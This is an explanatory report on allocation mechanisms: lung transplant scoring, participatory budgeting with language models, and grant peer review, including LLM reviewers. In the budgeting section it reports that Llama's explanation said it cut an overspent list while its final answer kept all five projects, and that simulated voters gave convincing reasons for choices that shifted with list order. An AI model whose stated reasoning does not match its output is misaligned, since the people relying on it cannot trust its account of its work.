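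They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and had 4.6 fewer deaths, while type A patients would have received about 49 fewer transplants and had 4.1 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105. The mistake therefore mainly changed which patients died, and a committee that tracked only total deaths would have missed it.

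### The Board overrules the committee

The score matters only if organ procurement organisations offer lungs in the order it produces. In October 2025 HRSA reported that they had been passing over higher-ranked candidates more often, and that the increase coincided with the new lung policy. On 20 November OPTN's Board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, reduced the other weights in proportion, and replaced the two distance scales with one. The Board hoped that shorter distances and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the order easier to follow.

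The new scale matters more than the new weight. Under the old scales, a patient 1,000 nautical miles away got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points. If the Board had raised the weight to 15% but kept the shape of the old scales, Ruth would still have been almost 4 points ahead of Tom.

According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change because it feared more deaths among the most urgent patients. The Board used an emergency procedure that let it act before consulting the public. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, pointed out in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the change took nearly six months to take effect, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Sinha also objected that nobody had modelled the combined effect of the three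 changes to blood type rules since 2023.

The Board had a serious problem to solve, because even a carefully chosen formula gives the public little control if coordinators ignore its ranking. But OPTN acknowledges that the change won't completely stop coordinators from ignoring it, and an anonymous transplant physician commented that out-of-order offers had already fallen to their earlier level. OPTN plans to analyse August 2025 to May 2026 separately, as a period of greater awareness of the problem, which should help show whether scrutiny alone was enough to reduce out-of-order offers.

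The consultation closed in July 2026. Unless the Board adopts it permanently, the emergency change expires after twelve months, which would be in May 2027 if the year runs from the day the new weights took effect. As of early December 2026, no final decision appears to be public. The survey's respondents had ranked placement efficiency last and the committee had followed them, but the Board was able to increase its weight anyway.

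### Kidneys and pancreases

OPTN had planned to move every organ to continuous distribution. The kidney and pancreas committees had received a second round of simulations (OPTN, *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*). The MIT researchers had also extended their method to kidneys (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025, *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*). In early 2025 the pancreas committee was still working out how to handle urgent cases.

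HRSA then told OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with organs going to patients out of order, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*. As of early December 2026, no end to the pause appears to have been announced publicly, and kidneys and pancreases still go to patients under the older rules.

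## City budgets: language models that shortlist, predict and vote

People who answered the lung survey weighed general goals, and a formula then ranked the patients. In *participatory budgeting*, residents choose the projects themselves. A city sets aside part of its budget, and residents propose ways to spend it and vote on which proposals to fund. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has spread to cities such as Paris, Warsaw and New York.

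*Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of the process. Residents submit ideas, and experts estimate the costs. Organisers then remove proposals that are impractical or repeat others. Residents vote on what is left, and a counting rule turns their votes into a set of projects the city can afford. In one cycle, Cambridge, Massachusetts, received more than 1,300 proposals and spent months reducing them to 20.

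### How the counting rule changes the result

Most cities start with the project that has the most votes and work down the list, funding each one that still fits the budget. Suppose ten residents have €100,000 to divide among three projects:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A | €60,000 | Residents 1 to 6 |
| B | €40,000 | Residents 1 to 5 |
| C | €40,000 | Residents 7 to 10 |

A and B have the most votes and use up all the money. Residents 7 to 10 make up 40% of the voters, and C would cost 40% of the budget, but those residents get nothing.

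The *method of equal shares*, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron proposed in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, avoids this by giving each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the steps:

1. Drop any project that its supporters can't afford between them.
2. Fund the remaining project with the most votes, ignoring supporters who have run out of money. (Someone who can pay only half as much as the others counts as half a vote.)
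3. Split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters, then start again.

In the example, each resident has €10,000. A comes first, and its six supporters pay €10,000 each. B's five supporters have now spent everything, so B drops out. C's four supporters still have €40,000 between them and pay €10,000 each. The city funds A and C, and everyone gets something they voted for.

This version measures satisfaction by cost, so someone who supports both A and B gets one and a half times as much satisfaction from A as from B. If each funded project counted equally, the rule would start with B, which costs each supporter the least, at €8,000. A's supporters would then have only €20,000 left, and A would lose despite having the most votes. B and C would win, with €20,000 unspent. A city that adopts equal shares therefore has to decide what counts as satisfaction and what to do with leftover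 money. Cities usually handle the leftover money by running the calculation with an imaginary budget somewhat larger than the real one.

The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares in 2023 to divide CHF 50,000. Residents proposed 161 ideas, 33 reached the ballot, and each voter spread ten points over at least three of them. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,703 people voted and 17 projects won, compared with seven if the city had funded the most popular ones. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, those seven would all have been city-wide or in the central district.

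The most prominent loser was "Wild bees' paradise". It was the third most popular project, with support from 34% of voters, but it would have cost CHF 20,000, or 40% of the budget. Its supporters' equal shares came to about CHF 16,800 before any top-up, which wouldn't have covered the cost even if they had spent nothing on other projects.

Any rule that favours cheap projects will fund more of them, so having 17 winners instead of seven isn't an improvement in itself. The better evidence for equal shares is that five districts got more projects than they would have under the usual rule and none got fewer, and that residents in the researchers' surveys considered it fairer. Some of the benefit probably came from the proposals. The city had told residents that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, and the average project on the ballot cost 14% of the budget, about half the usual share in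 345 earlier votes elsewhere. When Pournaras and colleagues applied equal shares to 38 comparable past votes, where the proposers had expected the usual rule, representation improved much less than in Aarau.

Cities in Poland and the Netherlands have also used the method. In Winterthur, another Swiss city, a 2025 committee on cultural funding combined people's points with assessments by small groups and converted both into spending power. According to *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025), this version also produces "voting receipts", which is possible because the method tracks who paid for what.

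### Predicting which proposals will be popular

Zambrano and colleagues tested whether AI could help organisers shorten the list of projects, using past votes from Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. They first gave GPT-4o mini or Mistral Large 3 the whole ballot and asked for the best 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of projects. The choices were close to random. Adding the previous campaign's winners made the choices worse, partly because the models made more things up.

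Predictions were better when the researchers asked for the number of votes a single project would get and showed the model the most similar fifth of the projects from the previous campaign, plus three similar ones from the same district, all with their vote counts. Mistral then put roughly 70% to 78% of pairs of projects in the right order, depending on the campaign. In Toulouse it got 70% right, compared with about 55% without past votes and 65% for the best conventional statistical model, so the past votes made more difference than the type of model.

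A predicted ranking can order most pairs of projects correctly and still place some winners near the bottom, so cutting the bottom of the list is risky. In Toulouse in 2024, 72 of 183 projects won funding. Even with the best predicted ranking, a shortlist had to include the top 140 projects to contain all 72 winners, so the city could have cut less than a quarter of the ballot without losing one. With a random order, the shortlist would need about 181 projects. The paper gives a much lower figure for chance, which makes the models look worse than guessing, but that figure appears to measure something else. In Wrocław in 2017, where only five of 50 projects won, the shortlist needed between about five and 29 projects to contain all the winners, depending on the model and the instructions.

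The tests also started from projects the cities had already approved for the ballot, because the original proposals weren't available, so they give little indication of how well a model would cut 1,300 raw ideas to 20. A system that learns from past votes will favour whatever residents liked last time, including projects the city has already built. Zambrano and colleagues warn that people might also learn to write proposals that appeal to the predictor. They recommend using predictions as one factor among several, with people reviewing the results.

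Perfect predictions could do harm too. Suppose the city in the example has room for only two projects on its ballot, and a model correctly predicts six votes for A, five for B and four for C. C would be left off the ballot. Equal shares would fund A first, then B if the city topped up the budget to use the leftover money. That is the same result as under the usual rule, and the four residents who wanted C would have had nothing to vote for. A city that uses a proportional counting rule therefore needs a proportional shortlist, which requires knowing who supports each project as well as how many people do.

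### Guessing what residents want

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, went further and asked language models to choose the winners. They used 24 small budget votes, each with 10 or 20 projects and about 75 voters recruited online. The models received either the actual votes, the same votes rewritten as ordinary prose, or only each voter's age, sex and education. The researchers then compared how satisfied voters would be with the models' choices and with those of a standard algorithm that had the real votes.

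| What the model was given | Satisfaction compared with the algorithm | Answers that followed the format and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 67% | 80% |
| Votes rewritten as prose | 70% | 75% |
| Age, sex and education only | 68% | 72% |

These figures are averages over three models (Llama-3.1-70B, NVIDIA's adjusted version of it, and Qwen2.5-72B) and three sets of instructions. Damle and Faltings conclude that models can infer what a community wants without seeing its votes. But an ordinary program scores 100% when it has the votes, so the figures with and without votes may be similar mostly because the models used the votes badly. With better instructions, Qwen reached 90% with the real votes and 82% without them, as one would expect if votes contain useful information.

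The prose test is also easier than reading real comments. GPT-4o wrote the text from the votes, so each passage started from a clear set of choices. Residents' own comments may be vague or contradictory, or about something that isn't on the ballot.

Some of the mistakes were basic. In one case, Llama chose five projects costing about $816,000 with a budget of $500,000. In its explanation, it cut the list to three because of the overspend, but its final answer still included all five. In another case, it chose only $137,000 worth of projects, although there was enough money for many more. A city could avoid both errors by using a language model only to interpret comments and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. The model could still misread comments, and those errors would be much harder to spot than an overspent budget.

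### Inventing counting rules

A language model can also help write the counting rule before anyone votes. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote short programs that give each project a score, and the city would fund projects in order of score until the money ran out. The researchers ran each program on past votes and rated it by how much its results satisfied voters, with a large penalty if they fell below a set level of fairness. They kept the best programs, had the model combine and modify them, and repeated the process.

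One of the resulting formulas was

score = √(share of voters who support the project) / (1 + cost / budget)

Thach and colleagues used 617 real votes from four countries, training on small ones and testing on others. The fairness measure looks at groups of voters who all support the same projects and whose share of the budget would pay for them. It checks how close the worst-off member of each group comes to the satisfaction those projects would have given. These are the results for 225 votes with at least 1,000 voters each, when satisfaction depends on cost:

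| Rule | Satisfaction (maximum 100%) | Fairness (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes first | 97.1% | 0.686 |
| Equal shares, with leftover money spent on the most popular projects | 79.7% | 0.927 |
| Rules written by the model | 81.4% | 0.901 |

The model's rules produced slightly more satisfaction than equal shares, but slightly less fairness. On the smaller test votes, they did slightly better on both. That is impressive for such simple formulas, but an average can hide bad results in particular cases. In the example, the formula scores B at 0.51, A at 0.48 and C at 0.45, so it funds B and A and gives residents 7 to 10 nothing. Equal shares can't leave them with nothing, because it keeps funding projects as long as any group of supporters can still afford one.

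This is nonetheless a fairly safe use of AI. The model is used only before the vote, to produce a formula that a council can debate, test on old ballots and reject. If the council adopts it, anyone can use it to check the count. But the researchers chose how to measure satisfaction and fairness and how to balance them, so a council that adopted the formula would also adopt those choices.

### Voting in people's place

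Few residents take part in most budget votes, so several researchers have asked whether models could vote on behalf of those who don't. In Pittsburgh, each participant's model learned from dozens of their answers, and a Borda count combined the models' rankings. A language model can instead vote based on a short description of a person, which is much quicker but gives the model far less information about them.

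*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B with 180 students who had voted on 24 projects for Zurich. When each student chose five projects, GPT-4 Turbo's choices matched about one and a half of them on average, versus the one expected by chance. With a description of the student's district, interests and priorities, it matched a little over two. The overall ranking was more accurate, with about 77% of pairs of projects in the same order as in the students' vote, because errors about individuals partly cancelled out.

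When the instructions described the voter only as a university student, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling, but the students did not. More detailed descriptions reduced this bias but made the students look more self-interested than they were. Students gave only about half their votes to their own district and favourite type of project, while GPT-4 stuck to those preferences more closely.

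The order in which the projects were listed also affected the results. When the researchers reversed the list, LLaMA-2 produced a ranking almost unrelated to its original one, and reversing only the identification numbers moved some of GPT-4's lowest-ranked projects up. Each simulated voter gave convincing reasons for its choices either way, so reading the explanations one at a time wouldn't have revealed the shift, which appeared only when the researchers added up the votes.

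*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) studied a larger set of votes, including Aarau's and three US presidential elections. It tested six language models, the newest being GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, and compared each model's ballot with the real one by counting how many pairs of options both ordered the same way. Agreement was 84.5% for the US elections, where a coin toss would get half right, but only 5.68% for individual ballots in Aarau, where voters had ten points to distribute among 33 projects.

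The collective result for Aarau was much closer. With equal shares or a similar proportional rule, agreement averaged about 70%, well above the figure for funding the most popular projects first. Equal shares funded just over half the projects on the ballot, and two unrelated sets of 17 winners out of 33 would have about nine in common by chance. To allow for this, the researchers compared the same number of winners under each rule, and equal shares still did better. They think this is because cheap projects need little support, so they tend to win regardless of who votes.

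They also tested whether AI could make up for people who don't vote. In one version, they took 252 people who had voted in Aarau, removed 126 with little interest in politics, and had a model vote on behalf of 94 of them. This repaired up to 50% more of the damage to the result than voting on behalf of people chosen at random. The absolute changes were small, as replacing likely non-voters restored fewer than two lost winning projects on average and removed about one that shouldn't have won. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), a later overview, presents the findings as a reason to adopt proportional rules as a safeguard when AI represents absent voters.

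But the "absent" voters in this test had all voted and answered surveys about their views. Real non-voters may want different things, and a city usually knows much less about them. People's project preferences were the most important information the models received, and leaving them out reduced agreement by 18%. A city that wants to represent absent residents accurately would therefore have to ask them what they want, and it could ask those who are willing to answer to vote instead. Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing people who choose not to vote.

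None of these experiments used a model released in 2026. Current models would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes and be less sensitive to the order of a list. But they may not be much better at guessing individual votes, because the description of a voter leaves out so much. In Aarau, a small conventional neural network trained on the same personal details slightly outperformed all six language models, which suggests that the predictions were limited more by the details than by the models.

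### An agent that knows its owner

A personal agent could have much more information. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed that people in online organisations let AI "stewards", trained on their past actions, vote for them. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* explains that he hoped this would deal with low turnout and reduce the influence of large token holders. Each person would have their own model, unlike in Deep Funding, his earlier design.

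BeTrueCore, which promotes a rival voting system, objects that the agent would interpret people's values when they could express those values themselves. The objection is serious because an agent trained on past behaviour, like the fitted models in Pittsburgh, could keep voting based on its owner's old views after the owner had changed their mind. If thousands of people used agents built on the same model, a bias like GPT-4's towards transport could also move all their votes in the same direction.

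Without an agent, people often don't vote at all, or they copy the vote of somebody well known. An agent that shows its owner a draft ballot and asks about the choices it can't easily make could improve on both. People's control over their votes would depend on whether they read the draft. High turnout would no longer be evidence that many residents had thought about the question, and a council might mistake it for a strong mandate.

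### What cities use now

Governments mostly use AI for simpler tasks. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, which examines 50 cases from 22 countries. The most common uses were sense-making (sorting and summarising what people write), virtual assistance and translation. Most projects were pilots or one-offs. The chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes the use of AI agents for participation as still "very limited", though it mentions agents that speak for citizens as a future possibility. The cases come from desk research, and the report cautions against generalising from them.

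The British city of Cambridge used an AI tool to analyse comments on neighbourhood design, and its consultation team estimated that this halved the time needed. New York offers automatic translation on its participation platform, and Bogotá's chatbot lets residents take part through WhatsApp. None of these systems chooses projects, but a summary can influence the choice if officials read it instead of the comments.

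The UK government's tool, Consult, automatically finds the main themes in consultation responses. A consultation with 30,000 responses can occupy 25 analysts for three months. In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and helped reduce reviewers' bias, but had trouble identifying missing themes. The OECD also reports that analysts wanted more control over some steps.

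### Where mistakes are hardest to notice

The count is the easiest part for residents to check. If a city publishes its voting rule and the anonymous ballots, anyone can repeat the calculation, and a list of winners that exceeds the budget is obvious. A voting agent's mistake is harder to find, but the agent's owner can compare its ballot with their own opinion. People whom a city represents without asking them would have less reason to check.

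Mistakes in the shortlist are the hardest to notice because voters see only the shortlisted projects. Someone whose project was left out may know it is missing, but no vote count shows how popular it would have been. Deep Funding's candidates faced a similar problem when the model that won an earlier contest picked most of the new entries. Mistakes in summarising residents' ideas are nearly as hard to notice, since a need left out of the summary may never become a proposal.

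Committees make such mistakes too. Zambrano and colleagues describe shortlisting as obscure and poorly documented even without AI. A published algorithm could make shortlisting more open, as long as the city also publishes every rejected proposal and the reason for rejecting it. The city could then add to each ballot a few feasible proposals chosen at random from those the model rejected. If some of them won, residents would know the model was rejecting projects they wanted.

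## Research grants: how reliable panels are, and how AI judges compare

Research funders mostly leave both the shortlist and the final choice to experts, whereas city residents can vote on shortlisted projects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends around $50 billion a year on health research, about 80% of it through competitive grants (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026, *Why do reviewers disagree?*).

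### From reviews to a funding line

At NIH, a panel of scientists handles the applications on one subject. About three panel members review each application in depth and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The panel discusses the differences between their scores, then averages its members' scores for overall impact. NIH uses these averages to decide what to fund.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees British government research funding, assesses applications. Outside academics score each application from 1 to 6, and UKRI drops those with low averages. Members of a separate panel then read the reviews and give the remaining applications provisional scores from 0 to 10. Finally, the panel meets, agrees on scores and ranks the applications without knowing where the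 *funding line*, the point in the ranking where the money runs out, will fall.

### How far reviewers agree

Records of real NIH reviews aren't available for study, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues replicated the process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about which applications were better (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

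This was a hard test because NIH had eventually funded all the projects. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* describes one batch as excellent and the other, which needed revision first, as good, so reviewers had no bad projects to pick out.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review a similar mix of 48 applications. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and they estimated that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

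Hesselberg and colleagues studied the ordinary run of applications at four Norwegian funders, with 134,991 reviews in all. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With the three to five reviews that applications typically received, reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Expert reviewers disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

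Reviewers can also agree closely without being reliable. At the Foundation Dam, scores differed from the average for the same application by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap among the four funders. Its reliability was also the lowest, because the applications all got similar scores. This may be relevant to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found very high agreement in a European Union scheme and suggests that the proposals' high quality partly explains it. If nearly every proposal gets a high mark, reviewers will agree, but their marks won't help much in choosing between proposals.

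### Why a panel can still separate strong from weak

Suppose the quality of proposals varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each reviewer's score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1.73 points. The reliability of one review is then 1 / (1 + 1.73²), or 0.25, which is typical of the Norwegian funders. Given two proposals at random, two reviewers would rank them in opposite orders 42% of the time. How often they disagree about a particular pair depends on how far apart the proposals are:

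| Gap in quality | Two reviewers disagree | One reviewer is right | The average of five reviewers is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points (strong against weak) | 20% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 1.5 points (strong against average) | 39% | 73% | 91% |
| 0.5 points (strong against nearly as strong) | 49% | 58% | 68% |

A panel like this would almost never fund the weak proposal ahead of the strong one, but it would often choose wrongly between two good ones. When success rates are low, many of the decisions that matter are between good proposals. Deep Funding's jurors had the same difficulty when both projects in a pair were important. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If all five dislike an unfamiliar method, averaging their scores won't correct for that.

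Real reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* set a hypothetical funding line and measured how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of it. They agreed 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the top ones. The two scores for a poor application were further apart than those for a top one, but both were usually on the unfunded side of the line.

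Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how many real decisions depend on this kind of variation. They used 2,705 applications to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which had funded 620 of them. For each application, they repeatedly drew new sets of scores at random from its panel's scores, so that some members counted twice and others not at all, and then ranked the applications again.

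| Result over all the reruns | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Of the 620 winners, 59% missed out in at least one rerun. This figure overstates the role of luck in one respect, since an application that missed out just once counted as "sometimes funded". But it probably also misses some of the luck, because the panel members' scores weren't independent. They had all heard the same discussion, usually led by the two members who knew the application best. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their reruns did.

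### Whether better scores lead to better research

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so their scores also need to be checked against later results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) did this for more than 130,000 NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, after allowing for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Panels therefore seem to learn something from a proposal that the applicant's record doesn't show.

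A 2016 reply, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed only the best-scoring grants in the same data and concluded that their scores did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. It also cited two smaller NIH studies, one of more than 400 renewed grants and one of 1,492 grants, that found no correlation between scores and output. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* found almost no correlation among 117 funded research groups, though a sample that small would easily miss a weak one.

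The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Across 130,000 grants, a small average difference is easy to detect, but it does little to help a panel choose between two applications near the funding cutoff. The 2016 reply accepts that peer review can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. Neither analysis could follow the applications that NIH rejected, so neither could compare them with the funded ones, which is where a panel's judgment should be most reliable. Citations are also an imperfect metric. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable idea for a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

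### What discussion adds

In the replication of NIH's process, reviewers also met in panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, no better than chance. Someone who observed only one meeting could easily have mistaken the panel's consensus for accuracy.

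But panels have reasons to meet besides reaching agreement. A panel makes somebody responsible for the result, and it can throw out a review that is plainly biased or mistaken. It can also consider the grants as a whole, for example by making sure that some go to promising young researchers. Members can ask one another about something they don't understand, much as Optimism's Grants Council could question an applicant.

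For *Applicants as reviewers* (2026), Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues interviewed panel members at the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder. Many valued hearing other perspectives, but they also mentioned dominant personalities and flagging motivation as the day went on. One said a single difficult person could make a whole panel unfair. A panel also doesn't guarantee that applicants learn the reasons for a decision, since the foundation's applicants didn't usually receive written feedback.

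### Drawing lots

Panels that can't tell good applications apart could choose among them by lottery. Graves and colleagues suggested that panels sort applications into those they will certainly fund, those they will certainly reject, and a middle group that enters a draw. In their data, 255 applications would be funded outright, and 788 would enter a draw for the other 365 grants, each with a 46% chance. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her co-authors also recommend removing the weaker proposals and choosing among the rest at random. Some funders already use partial lotteries like these.

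A lottery ignores any information the panel still has about the proposals in the middle group. In the worked example, five reviewers picked the better of two close proposals 68% of the time, while a lottery would pick it 50% of the time. But with a lottery, nobody in the middle group can lose because a panel member dislikes their university or their approach. Whether a lottery is better depends on how much the panel's choices within this group reflect judgment and how much they reflect favouritism, which can't be determined from how often reviewers agree.

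A lottery would also save relatively little money. In the Australian round, peer review accounted for 9% of the total cost, while 85% fell on applicants, who spent a median of 22 working days on each application. Large savings would therefore require shortening the application form as well as the meeting.

### Applicants who review one another

In *distributed review*, each grant applicant reviews several rival applications. The Volkswagen Foundation tried this in 2024 on 140 interdisciplinary proposals, alongside its usual panel, and agreed to fund the choices of both. Each proposal received about ten reviews. The foundation discarded the highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest.

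| | Distributed review | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| People reviewing | About 320 | 8 |
| Proposals chosen | 10 | 11 |
| Time to a decision | About 6 weeks | 13 to 14 weeks |
| Total hours of work | 1,763 | 279 |
| Average hours of reviewing per person | 5.6 | 11.2 |

The two processes chose three of the same proposals. Two random selections would share at least three only about 3% of the time, so the reviewers and the panel agreed somewhat on quality. The panel process had also shortlisted nine of the ten proposals that applicants chose. Still, most of the winners under each process would not have received a grant under the other.

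Butters and colleagues reran the applicants' scores much as Graves and colleagues had done. On average, 5.5 of the ten winners won again, and no proposal won every time. The Australian panels looked much more stable, but their members had already influenced one another, whereas the applicants scored alone. The reviewer's general harshness accounted for more of the variation in applicants' scores (20%) than the proposal did (9%), although discarding the extreme scores reversed this.

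Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. Trimming, which means dropping each proposal's highest and lowest scores before averaging, limits the damage. Suppose ten reviewers' honest scores for a proposal, from 1 to 9, are 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. If one reviewer gives it a 1 instead of a 7, the average falls from 6.7 to 6.1 without trimming, but only from 6.75 to 6.5 with it. Even a quarter of a point can matter near the funding line. A safer method is to split applicants into two pools and have each pool review the other, so that nobody's scores affect their own chances. The foundation decided against this because its proposals were too varied. A few applicants did give consistently low scores, and trimming removed most of those scores.

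UKRI has similarly reported that using distributed review for its early-career AI fellowships cut the time to a decision by 53% to 65%. A trial by the US National Science Foundation gave reviewers bonus points, which led to concerns that the scheme would favour consensus. Rewards for predicting a jury can have the same effect.

Distributed review also gives funders less control over the direction of the funding. Volkswagen Foundation staff said they sometimes had to remind a panel what a competition was for, and they couldn't do this with hundreds of people working separately. Butters and colleagues suggest a veto or a second stage for funders who want to keep that influence. Most applicants who answered a survey about the trial felt positive about doing it again (83% of winners and 60% of losers). Only 51% thought their reviewers had good expertise, though.

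### Language models as reviewers

Thelwall and colleagues had six language models score 2,267 applications from four UKRI competitions held in 2023. To keep the applications confidential, UKRI allowed only models that could run on a system cut off from the internet. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google, which scored each application ten times with differently worded instructions. The table compares its average with individual people's scores, using Spearman correlations:

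| | Two people | One person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Panel members | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The model was therefore slightly worse than an outside reviewer at predicting another reviewer's opinion. If reviewers' errors are independent of one another's and of the model's, these figures imply that a single reviewer's opinion would correlate at about 0.49 with the average opinion of a very large group of reviewers, and the model's at about 0.38. The model's correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.26, which is higher than the 0.24 between two reviewers, but this doesn't mean the model outperformed people, because the difference arises only from an average containing less noise.

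The comparison with panel members is less fair to the model. The panel members had all read the same reviews before scoring, which the model had not, and this would have increased their agreement. The model also saw only two sections of each application. Given two applications, it picked the one with the higher average score from the outside reviewers between 57% and 61% of the time. A newer model given the whole application might do better.

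A higher correlation with reviewers' scores doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because a model that matched reviewers perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) tested models on Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's correlation with the experts was 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full text. The data are well known because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used reviews from the same research council to show, in 1997, that reviewers had favoured men and people with ties to the committee.

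### The TASTE test

More advanced models have also struggled to match experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two research proposals on AI safety. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

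The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time. Other researchers did so an estimated 77% of the time, though this figure applies to fairly clear cases. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without the filter for confidence, which is barely better than chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal (17%), which discussion can fix. Others came from different expectations about what would work (23%) or from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

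With 92 pairs, the margin of error for a score of 60% is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 10 percentage points

so Fable 5's underlying accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals, some of them up to ten times. Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models, and if all 19 were guessing independently, the best would be expected to score about 60% by luck. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more secure. It is 17 points, with a margin of roughly 13, so the model is probably worse than they are, but it is hard to say by how much. Reliably telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses would take about 200 independent pairs.

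Fable 5 may have been weak at comparing proposals that answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more closely, although they were instructed not to. Models improved by 17 points on these pairs when the researchers removed the question, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

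Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time at carrying out general tasks as agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which can't be reliably distinguished from guessing on a test of 92 pairs. The test may also be too restrictive. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

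### Screening applications

A funder can use a model with limited accuracy if people check its decisions. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has a model score proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick review. The foundation rejects one of these proposals without the usual three detailed reviews only if both experts agree that it is weak.

Suppose the model wrongly marks down 10% of good proposals, and each of two experts independently makes the same mistake 20% of the time. The foundation would lose 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%, of its good proposals. But the experts may realise they are seeing only proposals the model scored poorly. If that makes each of them reject a good proposal half the time, the loss rises to 2.5%. Mixing in a few proposals the model scored highly would make the experts' opinions more independent and show how often they reject good work.

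The instructions given to a model also strongly affect its judgments. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well models recognise research proposals that experts consider unsound. With standard instructions, the open model Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved every sound one. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6% but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. Whoever writes the instructions therefore strongly influences how many applicants get a full hearing. Ranking the proposals and reviewing a fixed share from the bottom avoids part of this problem, because a model that rates every proposal too highly can still put them in a useful order.

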